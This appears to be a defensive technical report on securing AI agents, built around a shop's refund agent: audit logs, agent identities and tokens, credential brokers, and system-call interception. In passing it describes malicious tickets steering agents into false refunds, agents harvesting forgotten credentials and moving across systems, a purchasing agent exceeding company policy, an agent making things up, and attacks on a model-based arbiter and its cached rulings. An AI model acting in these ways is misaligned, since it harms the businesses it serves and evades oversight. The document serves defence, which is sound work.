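Investigators can sometimes recover part of a lost trail. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the short pieces of text that models work with). When the testers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, though the alternatives reached at most about 4%. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is a poor substitute for passing on the identifier.

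### Four places to make the record

A company can record the same call in four places, and each record has different gaps.

| Where | What it captures well | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The task, the prompts and the order of steps | Calls made outside the framework | Possibly the agent itself, if it can write to the framework's files |
| Gateway | Exact arguments, the decision and the policy version | Calls that take another route | The gateway's administrators |
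| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The task, and the content of encrypted traffic | Administrators of the machine |
| Target system | Every access it is set to log, by any route | The task, and which agent acted if several share a key | The target's administrators |

An agent that can write and run code, unlike the refund agent, could write a script that connects straight to the customer database. The framework may record only that the agent ran a script. The operating system can record the new program and its connection, and the database can record the query. The gateway would have no entry because the script didn't go through it.

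The gateway is the best place to keep the main record because it holds the decision on each call and the agent can't edit the gateway's entries. The agent framework's logs add context, and the target system's logs provide an independent check.

Recording at this point needn't slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs and produces signed records. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. At the median, the refund agent's 20 calls would take about a sixth of a second longer per ticket, which a customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice.

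### Why an agent's own reasons are weak evidence

The Singapore Consensus advises developers to record agents' reasoning as well, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. This record can suggest why an agent acted, but it is weak evidence. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, with no guarantee that it matches the process that produced the call.

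The agent's explanation also depends on the same inputs as its action. Suppose a ticket falsely says that a manager has approved an exception to the returns policy. The agent requests the refund and gives "manager approved the exception" as its reason. An investigator who relied on that reason would be relying on the attacker's claim, but the layer's own record would contain no approval. An agent can also make things up without being misled, as one did in AISI's tests.

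The shop can tell exactly why the layer allowed the refund, because the record contains the rule, its version and the facts that the decision point checked. It can usually find only a probable reason why the agent asked for the refund, and an experiment is a better way to find it than the agent's own explanation. The shop can rerun the ticket several times with dummy tools, with and without the suspicious sentence. If the agent asks for the refund in 19 of 20 runs with the sentence and in one of 20 without it, the sentence very probably caused the request. The experiment needs the original inputs and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

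### Finding the calls that went round the layer

A trust layer can't count calls it never receives, so to estimate its coverage, an organization has to compare the layer's records with those of the systems the agents use.

Suppose the refund agent looks up one customer per ticket. Over 20 days, the customer database logs 10,000 calls made with the agent's key, and the trust layer records 9,700 of them. Coverage is 9,700 / 10,000, or 97%, so 3% of the calls appear to have bypassed the layer.

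The totals alone can be misleading. If 100 of the layer's 9,700 records are refused or failed calls that never reached the database, only 9,600 can match, and 400 database calls have no matching record. The shop should set those 100 records aside and match the rest to database calls one by one. This is easiest if the gateway attaches a unique request number to every call it passes on and the database logs that number. Without one, the shop has to match on the key, the customer and the time, allowing for differences between the clocks and for calls the agent repeated after an error.

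Say that all 9,700 records do match. The shop then sorts the remaining 300 database entries by request number, network address and time, and might find this:

| Calls | What they have in common | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | No request number; one server; 2 a.m. every night | An old script still has a copy of the agent's key |
| 70 | Valid request numbers; all within one afternoon | The calls went through the gateway, but the record store lost the entries |
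| 50 | No request number; one developer's laptop | Someone copied the key for testing |

Only 230 calls, or 2.3%, bypassed the layer. The other 70 passed its checks but then disappeared from the log, which needs a different fix. To stop the bypass, the shop would replace the key and give the new one only to the gateway. The gateway should also sign each request number, because a plain one is easy to fake.

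The check misses calls from an unregistered agent that uses a support worker's login. The database recognises agent calls by their key, so it won't count these among the 10,000. The shop can catch some of these agents by looking for human accounts that make lookups faster than a person could, or at four in the morning.

The same comparison works for payments and emails, using the payment system's ledger and the mail server's log. For fetch_url, the shop has no access to the logs of other people's websites, so it can use its own network's log of outgoing connections instead.

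### Hash-chained logs and what they don't prove

All of this assumes that nobody has changed the records. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, hashes link the entries. At level 3, someone also signs the entries digitally so that an outsider can verify them. Only two of the agent auditing approaches they surveyed had any protection that would reveal tampering.

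A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

Here H is the hash function, entry n is the new record and h(n − 1) is the previous fingerprint. If someone changes the refund in entry 5,000 from 180 euros to 80, the stored h(5,000) no longer matches the entry. Correcting h(5,000) makes h(5,001) wrong, so they would have to correct every later fingerprint in the log as well.

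But someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the rest of the chain. Changing entry 5,000 in a log of 10,000 means recomputing 5,001 hashes, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Deleting the last 50 entries requires no recomputing, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The shop therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the log's administrators can't reach. If it sends a copy to an outside service every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite only the entries made since the last copy without causing a mismatch. For the refund agent, that is about 70 calls on average.

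*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses storing these fingerprints on shared ledgers. A ledger makes more sense when several companies need to verify a log and don't want to rely on one custodian. For a single company, an independent timestamping service would probably be enough.

An intruder who steals the signing key can sign false entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent records, cites a 1997 report by Bellare and Yee on forward integrity, which limits the damage. The logging program regularly derives a new key from the old one and then destroys the old one. Someone who breaks in at noon can forge the afternoon's entries but lacks the keys needed to forge the morning's entries.

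Even a perfect chain can't establish that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the log is complete. The 230 lookups that bypassed the gateway would leave no gap in the chain, and only the comparison with the database reveals them.

### The log as a second customer database

A detailed log is also an attractive target for theft. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens. If the shop stored the full result of one get_customer call per ticket, it would copy 500 customer records into the log each day, or about 90,000 in six months. Engineers can often read logs even when they lack access to the customer database.

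The simplest remedy is redaction, removing a value before the program writes the record. Passwords, access tokens and full card numbers should never reach the log. Redaction works less well for free text because scanners miss a lot. It's better to store a reference to the ticket and a fingerprint of its text than to copy the text. The fingerprint would reveal a later edit, but it can't restore a deleted ticket.

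Redaction can also destroy evidence. For example, if the log blanks out every address, nobody can check afterwards whether the agent obeyed the rule that send_email may write only to the ticket's customer. Tokenised fields solve this by replacing each value with the same stand-in wherever it occurs, such as "address-7F2" for anna@example.com. An auditor can then compare the recipient's stand-in with the customer's without learning either address. The table that links stand-ins to real values has to be in a separate system with tighter access. Ordinary hashes are a poor choice for stand-ins because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Since the shop can reverse the stand-ins, the log still counts as personal data under EU law.

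Some details must stay readable, so the shop can encrypt those fields with a key that the log's administrators don't hold and release the key only for a named investigation. If each customer has a separate key, deleting it makes that customer's entries unreadable while leaving the hash chain intact. The shop can then honor a customer's right to have data erased without changing a log that nobody may alter. This works only if the hashes are computed from the encrypted text and nobody has kept another copy of the key.

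Finally, the shop needs to decide how long to keep its records, and the period can differ by field. It might keep encrypted message text for 30 days and the record of tool, amount, decision and stand-ins for a year. Shorter periods leave less data to steal, but the shop will discover some problems only after it has deleted the details.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes record-keeping and oversight duties mostly on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products. An agent that refunds online purchases is probably in neither group. The "High" in the shop's register is the shop's own label and has no legal meaning. If the shop also used an agent to screen job applicants, the duties would generally apply to that agent.

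These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

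The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, providers have to work out which events are relevant.

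*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that didn't happen. This is a broad interpretation of a short provision, but the practical point is sound. A record that a manager approved a refund is much more useful if it includes what was on the manager's screen.

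The European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight rule, requires a system's design to let people understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For an agent that makes payments, a safe state would presumably mean no half-finished payments.

The provider, roughly the company that develops the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the text. The deployer, the company that uses the system, has the same minimum under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. If deployers have reason to think the system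 presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the authorities. A company that builds its own agent may be both provider and deployer.

The duty to keep logs covers only those under the company's control, so a company that rents an agent should make sure its contract gives it the records. Articles 12 and 26 also refer to logs that the AI system itself generates. Records from a separate gateway may not count, so it would be unwise to rely on the gateway alone.

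Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Following those governance rules also fulfils their basic monitoring duty under Article 26. For machinery, the 2026 regulation moves most of the requirements into machinery law. The European Commission must write health and safety rules under that law that reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on logging and human oversight, and these rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

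## Giving agents identities and limited authority

The record of the 80-euro refund includes an agent and a principal, but those entries are only as reliable as the login used for the call. If the refund agent used a support worker's password, the payment system would record all of the agent's refunds under the worker's name.

### Why a borrowed login isn't enough

Giving an agent a worker's login is quick, but it lets the agent do everything that worker can do. Nobody can prove later which of them acted, and the organization can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the worker's.

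The usual alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry lets a purchasing agent reuse an existing service account with broad permissions. The agent reads email and places orders unattended. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has bought items outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The account's permissions allowed all of this, and the agent had no named sponsor responsible for its actions.

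Giving the agent its own service account would show who acted, but the account's permissions could still be too broad. In *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap*, Schneider points out that a customer-service agent with access to an order system might look up orders today and decide tomorrow that cancelling one is the best way to help.

An agent needs its own identity mainly so the company can set narrower limits on it. The identity doesn't restrain the agent by itself. If an attacker takes control of the refund agent through a malicious ticket, the agent will still log in correctly.

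### Five shortcuts to avoid

NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes five bad practices in early agent projects. The right-hand column below applies its advice to the shop.

| Practice | What goes wrong | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing credentials | Nobody can tell the agent from the person | Give the agent its own identity, tied to its owner |
| Long-lived keys and tokens | Anyone who copies one can use it, perhaps for months | Issue tokens that expire within minutes |
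| Broad access | The agent may try unexpected routes to its goal and do damage on the way | Permit one refund on one order |
| Running under a local user account | The agent acts as the user, with all the user's rights | Run the agent in a restricted environment under its own identity |
| Relying on human approval | People who get too many requests click "allow" without reading | Ask for approval rarely |

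NIST mainly argues that these problems are old and that existing identity standards solve much of them. This is convincing for an agent that the shop runs on its own machines, but less so for customers' own agents. If a customer gives a shopping agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO standards group is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says that work is in its early phases.

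Long-lived keys are probably the most urgent of the five to replace. Microsoft reports that it already sees abuse of API keys and other shared secrets in agent systems, and it expects the next target to be bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how systems should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

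### One refund, from sign-in to payment

The safer alternative is delegation, in which a person or system gives the agent part of its own authority for a task. For the 80-euro refund on ticket 48213, it could work like this:

1. **The user signs in.** In the morning, the head of customer support logs in and authorises the refund agent to work on tickets until 6 p.m. The shop's token service, the program that issues its tokens, stores this grant.
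2. **The agent proves which program it is.** The shop uses SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for identifying running software. A small service on the machine inspects the agent's process, for example to see which approved software package it came from, and compares it with a list of registered programs. If they match, the service issues a short-lived credential. The agent needs no stored password.
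3. **The agent exchanges these for a token.** It sends the token service evidence of the morning's grant together with its SPIFFE credential. The token service checks that the grant covers this agent and this ticket, then returns a token that lasts three minutes.
4. **The agent calls the refund API.** It attaches the token and a fresh proof that it is the token's rightful holder.
5. **The API checks both** and either pays the refund or refuses.

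The exchange in step 3 follows *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The standard distinguishes delegation, in which the new token names both the head of support and the agent, from impersonation, in which the token would name only the head of support and the refund API couldn't detect that an agent was involved.

The token is a short block of signed data. Its main fields might be:

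| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The shop's token service | Who issued the token |
| sub (subject) | Head of customer support | Whose authority the agent uses |
| act (actor) | `spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent` | Who is using it |
| aud (audience) | The refund API | Where the token is valid |
| scope | refund:create | What kind of action it allows |
| authorization_details | Order 99120, up to 80 euros | Which action exactly |
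| exp (expiry) | 10:45:00 UTC | When it stops working |
| cnf (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Which key the caller must hold |

The API first verifies the issuer's signature on the token and checks that it hasn't expired. It then checks the audience, so a token meant for the mail system won't work here, and the scope, so a token for looking up refunds can't be used to issue one. After that, it compares the order and amount in the call with those in the token.

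The last check is proof of possession. The agent has a private key that it never shares, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. For each call, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement of where the call is going and when. The API verifies the signature, so someone who copied the token from a log couldn't use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard for this method. The protection fails if the thief also gets the private key, so the key shouldn't be in a file that the agent can read.

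A short token lifetime gives limited protection because software works so fast. Suppose a thief steals a bearer token that lasts three minutes and permits any refund of up to 200 euros. At one refund a second, the thief could take 36,000 euros before the token expires. If the token were valid only for a single 80-euro order, the thief could take at most 80 euros.

The token service has to get the 80-euro refund limit from the order system, because an agent that could choose its own limit could be deceived into requesting a higher one. Even a correctly issued token doesn't show whether the customer sent the parcel back, so the shop still needs rules on the refund itself.

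Some agents also work when nobody is signed in. For this work, the shop could let the agent act under its own authority and name only the agent in the token. This would be more accurate than keeping the head of support's grant active for weeks, because the token would then name a person who might be on holiday. The register entry would still identify the agent's owner, and the shop could give the agent lower limits at night.

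### Narrowing authority at each step

A refund passes through several programs, and each should have less authority than the one before. Bhushan puts this as a rule that authority must narrow at every hop and never silently expand. In symbols:

A(next) = A(caller) ∩ P(receiver) ∩ T

Here A(caller) is the set of actions the caller may authorise, P(receiver) is what the receiving program may do, T is what the task needs, and ∩ means that only actions in all three sets are allowed. For the refund:

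| Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|
| Head of customer support | Refund any order up to 1,000 euros and edit customer records |
| Refund agent | Refund orders up to 200 euros |
| Refund agent on ticket 48213 | Refund order 99120, up to 80 euros |
| Payment system on this call | Pay 80 euros once, to the original card |

Each request has to include the caller's limits because the receiver often has more power than the caller. The payment system, for example, can pay anyone. If it checked only its own permissions, the refund agent could use it to make payments that the agent isn't allowed to make. Security engineers call a program that a caller can misuse in this way a confused deputy.

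Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this job because a scope such as "refund:create" covers every refund, whatever the order or amount. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) let a program request something more specific, such as "order 99120, up to 80 euros", using the authorization_details field in the token above. RAR standardizes where these details go, but the shop has to define what they mean, and the refund API has to interpret and enforce them.

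Transaction Tokens apply after the request enters the company's systems. The refund API may call a fraud checker, a ledger and a payment service, and without a token, each might be able to identify only the program that called it. The token carries the user's identity, the task and details such as the order number through all of these calls. A trusted service signs it, so a program along the way can't change the order number without detection. It is designed for programs that trust the same token issuer, so it wouldn't by itself carry the shop's authority over to a courier.

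A company may run its agent with one cloud provider and its payment system with another, and each provider identifies software in its own way. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is defining credentials and methods that would let such programs recognise one another. WIMSE would help the payment system verify that the caller is the refund agent, but the system would still need the token to determine what the agent may do.

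The Identity Assertion grant lets an organisation's login system confirm a user's identity to another organisation's service. Suppose a support worker at a shop uses an AI assistant that needs data from a courier's MCP server. The worker signs in to the shop, and the shop's login system gives the assistant a signed assertion for the courier. The assistant exchanges this for an access token from the courier, as MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) describes. The worker never sees a consent screen, and the courier keeps control of its own permissions. For example, when the workplace software maker Atlassian added this method to its MCP server, it continued to issue its own limited tokens after checking the assertion from the user's company.

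The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, argues that the method spares users repeated sign-ins and lets their organisation control which outside servers they reach. However, individual users no longer make that decision, so an administrator who approves a server too readily does so for all of them.

These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it adds | Maturity |
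|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Proof of which program is calling | Established |
| DPoP | A token that is useless without its key | IETF standard since 2023 |
| RAR | Permission for a specific action | IETF standard since 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Context that stays intact through internal calls | Still emerging in November 2026 |
| WIMSE | Program identities that work across systems | Working group still defining it in November 2026 |
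| Identity Assertion grant | Access to outside services through the company's login | IETF draft in July 2026, but already in use |

The Identity Assertion grant is already in use, though the IETF has not finished it, because MCP adopted it for an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The extension became stable on 18 June 2026. Its adopters include Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta (Carleton, 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). The shop could build the whole 80-euro refund with the three established methods and add the others when it needs them.

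### What MCP requires now

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the protocol's current rules, dated 28 July. Authorisation is optional, so a server can follow MCP and still accept calls from anyone who can reach it. Remote servers that control access should use OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent and exchange text with it directly should take their credentials from the local environment. These credentials can be the long-lived keys that NIST warns about.

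When an agent first calls a remote MCP server without a token, the server refuses the call and points to the right authorisation server. The agent's software then requests a token for that MCP server and attaches it to every later request. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass the agent's token to another system.

MCP servers may not pass on the tokens they receive, although doing so is a common shortcut. If the refund agent reaches the payment system through an MCP server, the server therefore needs a second token. These rules don't require that token to name the agent or the head of support, so the shop has to arrange this itself, for example with another token exchange.

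The rules also use bearer tokens. Someone who steals one can use it until it expires, but only on the server it was issued for. A company that wants proof of possession has to add it.

A third weakness appears in long tasks. When an agent needs a permission it lacks, its software should request a new token that combines the old permissions with the new one. This avoids repeated refusals, but over a long session the token for that server may collect every permission the agent has needed, which widens the agent's authority instead of narrowing it. The rules let an agent that acts on its own behalf stop instead of asking for more. Stopping is the better choice for the refund agent, because if it suddenly needs to edit customer records, something has probably gone wrong.

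The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made six changes to authorisation. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes them as clarifying established practice rather than adding new ideas. For example, the agent's software must now check who issued an authorisation response if the response includes that information. This makes it harder for one authorisation server to impersonate another.

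### When one agent delegates to another

So far the refund agent has acted directly for a person. The problem gets harder when one agent delegates to another, which then delegates to a third. For example, the shop's refund agent might ask a warehouse company's agent whether a parcel has come back, and the warehouse's agent might ask the courier's agent for the delivery scan.

OAuth can represent one party acting for another, but NHI Management Group warns in *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* that identity, responsibility and limits can become disconnected from one another in longer chains of delegation. The software company WorkOS notes that NIST considers this an open question, and tells developers who depend on long chains to "expect to pioneer".

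The token exchange standard partly solves this problem. Its actor field can contain an earlier actor, so the courier's token could list the warehouse's agent and, inside that entry, the shop's. But the standard requires the recipient to base its access decision only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as informational. The courier could learn that the shop's agent started the chain but would have no standard rule for acting on that fact.

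At least four things remain unsettled:

- **Permission to delegate.** The head of support authorised the refund agent. It isn't clear that this included bringing in another company's agent.
- **Comparing limits.** The courier can't easily tell whether "scan:view" is narrower than the warehouse's "returns:read", because each company defines its own permissions.
- **Changes of meaning.** The refund agent asks about one parcel, but the warehouse's agent might ask the courier for all of the customer's deliveries. If its token allows that, every formal check passes.
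- **Withdrawal.** If the shop cancels its agent's authority, tokens further down the chain may keep working until they expire.

Better token formats could help with the first two problems. The change of meaning is harder to address, because agents pass tasks to one another in ordinary language, and a token service can't verify that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

The simplest precaution is to keep chains short. The warehouse's agent could report back that it needs a delivery scan, and the shop's agent could then request one from the courier. Each request would involve only one delegation, made by the shop, but the shop's agent would need access to more services and would read more text written by outsiders. If a longer chain is unavoidable, the shop can set a maximum length and require each new token to expire no later than the one it came from.

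Standards work on agents is at an early stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying WIMSE and OAuth to agents instead of inventing new protocols. It is a draft for the IETF, not an agreed standard, though its contributors come from companies including Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

NIST's project grew out of the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. Its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI) leaves open whether the project will lead to a working demonstration. In October, NIST followed its post on bad practices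 with one on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The project may not help with the courier's agent at all. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. For now, a company that wants to accept requests from these agents will have to write its own rules.

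### Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

All of these methods depend on keys and tokens, and an agent may leak any secret it can read. If a payment key appears in the model's prompt, a malicious ticket could cause the agent to email the key to someone, or the agent might accidentally copy it into a log.

A credential broker prevents this by holding the secrets itself. To make a payment, the refund agent's model produces only the function name, order number and amount. The agent's software sends these to the broker, which verifies the agent's identity and submits the request to the decision point. If the decision point approves the call, the broker obtains a short-lived token, attaches it to the call and sends it to the refund API. The broker removes any secrets from the reply before passing it back. Bhushan recommends this arrangement and says that a model should never receive long-lived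 secrets or refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens without another sign-in.

For the refund agent, the broker can be part of the gateway. A broker matters even more for an agent that can run code, because it can search its machine for keys nobody meant to give it. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Bhushan cites an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an agent harvested credentials and moved across internal systems.

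A broker stops an agent from stealing a key but not from misusing it. A deceived refund agent can still request the wrong refund through the broker, which will attach a valid token if the rules allow the call. The broker must also tie each secret to a fixed destination. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent to send a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would attach the payment key.

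People can also undo the arrangement by giving an agent their passwords, which NIST points out could let it impersonate them. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask a user for more information during a task, though the MCP specification warns against using it for sensitive information. The shop should tell its staff that no agent will ever need their passwords, and block forms that ask for them.

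Brokers also put many secrets in one place, which is dangerous, as the 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift showed. Drift was an AI chat product that companies put on their websites and connected to other systems, including their Salesforce customer databases. It held an OAuth token for each connection. Thieves got into Drift's cloud systems, took the tokens and used them in August to export data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers said they knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The thieves also searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys that would give them access to further systems.

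The thieves didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's software, because the tokens were genuine. An audience check wouldn't have helped, since the thieves used the tokens where they were valid. Proof of possession would have helped only if Drift had kept the private keys somewhere the thieves couldn't reach, such as a hardware device that signs requests but never releases its keys. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage. A chat tool can add sales contacts without permission to export the whole customer database.

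## Choosing where to intercept calls

The shop's gateway can protect keys and refuse calls only when calls pass through it. A company can also check calls inside the agent's own program, on the network, in the operating system, or in the system that carries them out. Each place offers different information and has different gaps.

### Five places to check a call

An agent framework is software that developers use to build agents. A hook is code that the framework runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call. A gateway receives tool calls, while a network proxy handles all of a machine's outgoing traffic. The operating system handles system calls, which are a program's requests to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The target system is the system the agent acts on, such as the shop's payment system.

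| Place | What it can check | What escapes it | Who can switch it off | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework hook | The task, the agent's stated reason, the tool and its arguments | Whatever a tool does once it starts; agents built on other frameworks | Developers, and the agent if it can edit its own files | Depends on the framework; the call may go ahead |
| Gateway | The caller's identity, the tool and its exact arguments | Tools on the agent's own machine; calls by another route; a tool's hidden side effects | The gateway's administrators | Calls stop, unless someone has set it to let them through |
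| Network proxy | Destinations, and the content if it decrypts the traffic | Anything that stays on the machine; misuse of a permitted destination | Network administrators | Traffic stops if a firewall blocks direct connections; otherwise it may go round the proxy |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The business meaning of an action; effects on other machines | The machine's administrators | Fixed rules keep working; operations that need a ruling from a separate checker fail or hang |
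| Target system | The exact operation and the records it affects | The purpose of the call; damage in other systems | The target's administrators or its supplier | The operation can't run either |

In the 80-euro refund example, a framework hook can read the ticket and the agent's reason for paying. The gateway receives the tool name, order number and amount, while a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can detect only that the agent's machine has contacted another server. The payment system doesn't have the ticket, but its records show whether somebody has already refunded the order.

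Checks close to the agent have the most context but are also the easiest to bypass or remove. Microsoft also points out that each framework has its own hooks, so a company that uses three frameworks has to write the same rule three times, and its security team has no single place to review the rules.

### Why a tool's name isn't enough

The refund agent's tools are narrow, so a tool's name reveals a lot about the call. But coding agents usually have a shell tool, which runs any command the agent writes. A gateway that checked only tool names would receive the same name whether the agent was running a test or deleting a database, so it would have to allow all shell commands or block them all.

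Checking the text of a command helps only a little. In a sample hook from Google, a short script blocks any command that contains "rm -rf", the usual Unix way to delete a folder and everything in it. The sample shows developers how hooks work and isn't meant as a complete defence. If the agent ran a saved program that deleted the same folder, the command's text wouldn't show the deletion.

Even a tool with a narrow name can do more than its name suggests. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool called validate_patch that checks a proposed code change and then silently deletes a system file. The tool's name, arguments and output all look normal, and only the operating system receives the request to delete the file.

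### Checking system calls with AgentBouncer

AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel built for coding agents, intercepts system calls before the operating system carries them out. It reduces each one to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then looks for a ruling in this order:

1. **Earlier rulings.** If the arbiter, a language model, has already ruled on the same request during this run, AgentBouncer reuses the ruling.
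2. **The preset profile.** This is a list of 60 rules, all of which allow something, such as running standard system programs.
3. **Wider approvals.** When the arbiter allows a request, it can also approve everything in the same folder or under the same web address.
4. **The arbiter.** If nothing else applies, AgentBouncer asks the arbiter to judge whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it.

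The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation, and refuses anything unsafe. It requires more certainty that a request is safe when the request seems less necessary. For example, an agent may edit the shell's start-up file if its task is to change the shell's settings, but not if its task is to update a project's documentation.

At the level of system calls, installing a software package and sending stolen data both look like an encrypted connection to an address. AgentBouncer therefore also forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the arbiter can evaluate each request's full address and content.

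Joos and Pradel tested the system with 340 attacks, made by combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting an agent to carry them out. They also ran 85 ordinary coding tasks without an attack.

| Defence | What it checks | Attack success | Task completion, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The initial prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Drift | Whether each tool call fits a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
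| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentSpec | Each tool call, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each tool call, with a classifier | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% |

One task is worth 1.2 percentage points, so only large differences in task completion are informative. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel can kill a program that does something harmful, but in 24 attacks it acted after the damage was complete. When AgentBouncer refuses a system call, the tool gets an ordinary permission error and can often carry on. AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail.

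The arbiter made only about eight of the roughly 28,000 decisions in an average task. Yet when the testers removed it and refused everything outside the profile, no attack succeeded and task completion fell to 8.2%, because fixed rules were too strict for open-ended coding work.

Most of the 36 successful attacks involved steps that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. In two cases a cached ruling was too broad. For instance, the arbiter approved a whole system folder after a harmless request, and a malicious tool later read something else in it. Attackers can also influence the arbiter by planting text in the task description, which it reads. Attacks that did this succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others.

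The system's own developers produced these results, using one coding agent. The interception follows the idea of a reference monitor, but the arbiter falls short of one because it is a language model. This approach makes most sense for agents that have to run arbitrary commands. The refund agent doesn't need to, and Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for predictable tasks.

### What the current MCP revision changes for gateways

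Running a gateway in front of MCP servers used to be harder because an agent's software first opened a session, and its later requests had to reach a server copy with a record of that session. The gateway also had to read the contents of each message to find out which tool the agent was calling. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, reports that companies mostly never wrote rules such as limiting each customer to ten database queries a minute, because enforcing them was too difficult.

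The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, removes sessions. Every request to a remote server stands alone and names its method and tool in HTTP headers, the labelled lines that come before a web message. For a refund, they might be:

```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Param-Cents: 8000
```

The last header is optional. A server's developers can mark an argument for copying into a header if it is text, a whole number or a true-or-false value. The shop would therefore give the amount in cents, to make it a whole number.

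These headers are copies of what the message contains. A gateway that checked only the headers could approve read_ticket while the message called issue_refund. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to reject requests whose headers and message disagree, so the gateway's rule works only if the server does this check. For refunds, the gateway should read the message itself. Headers are good enough for simpler jobs such as counting calls.

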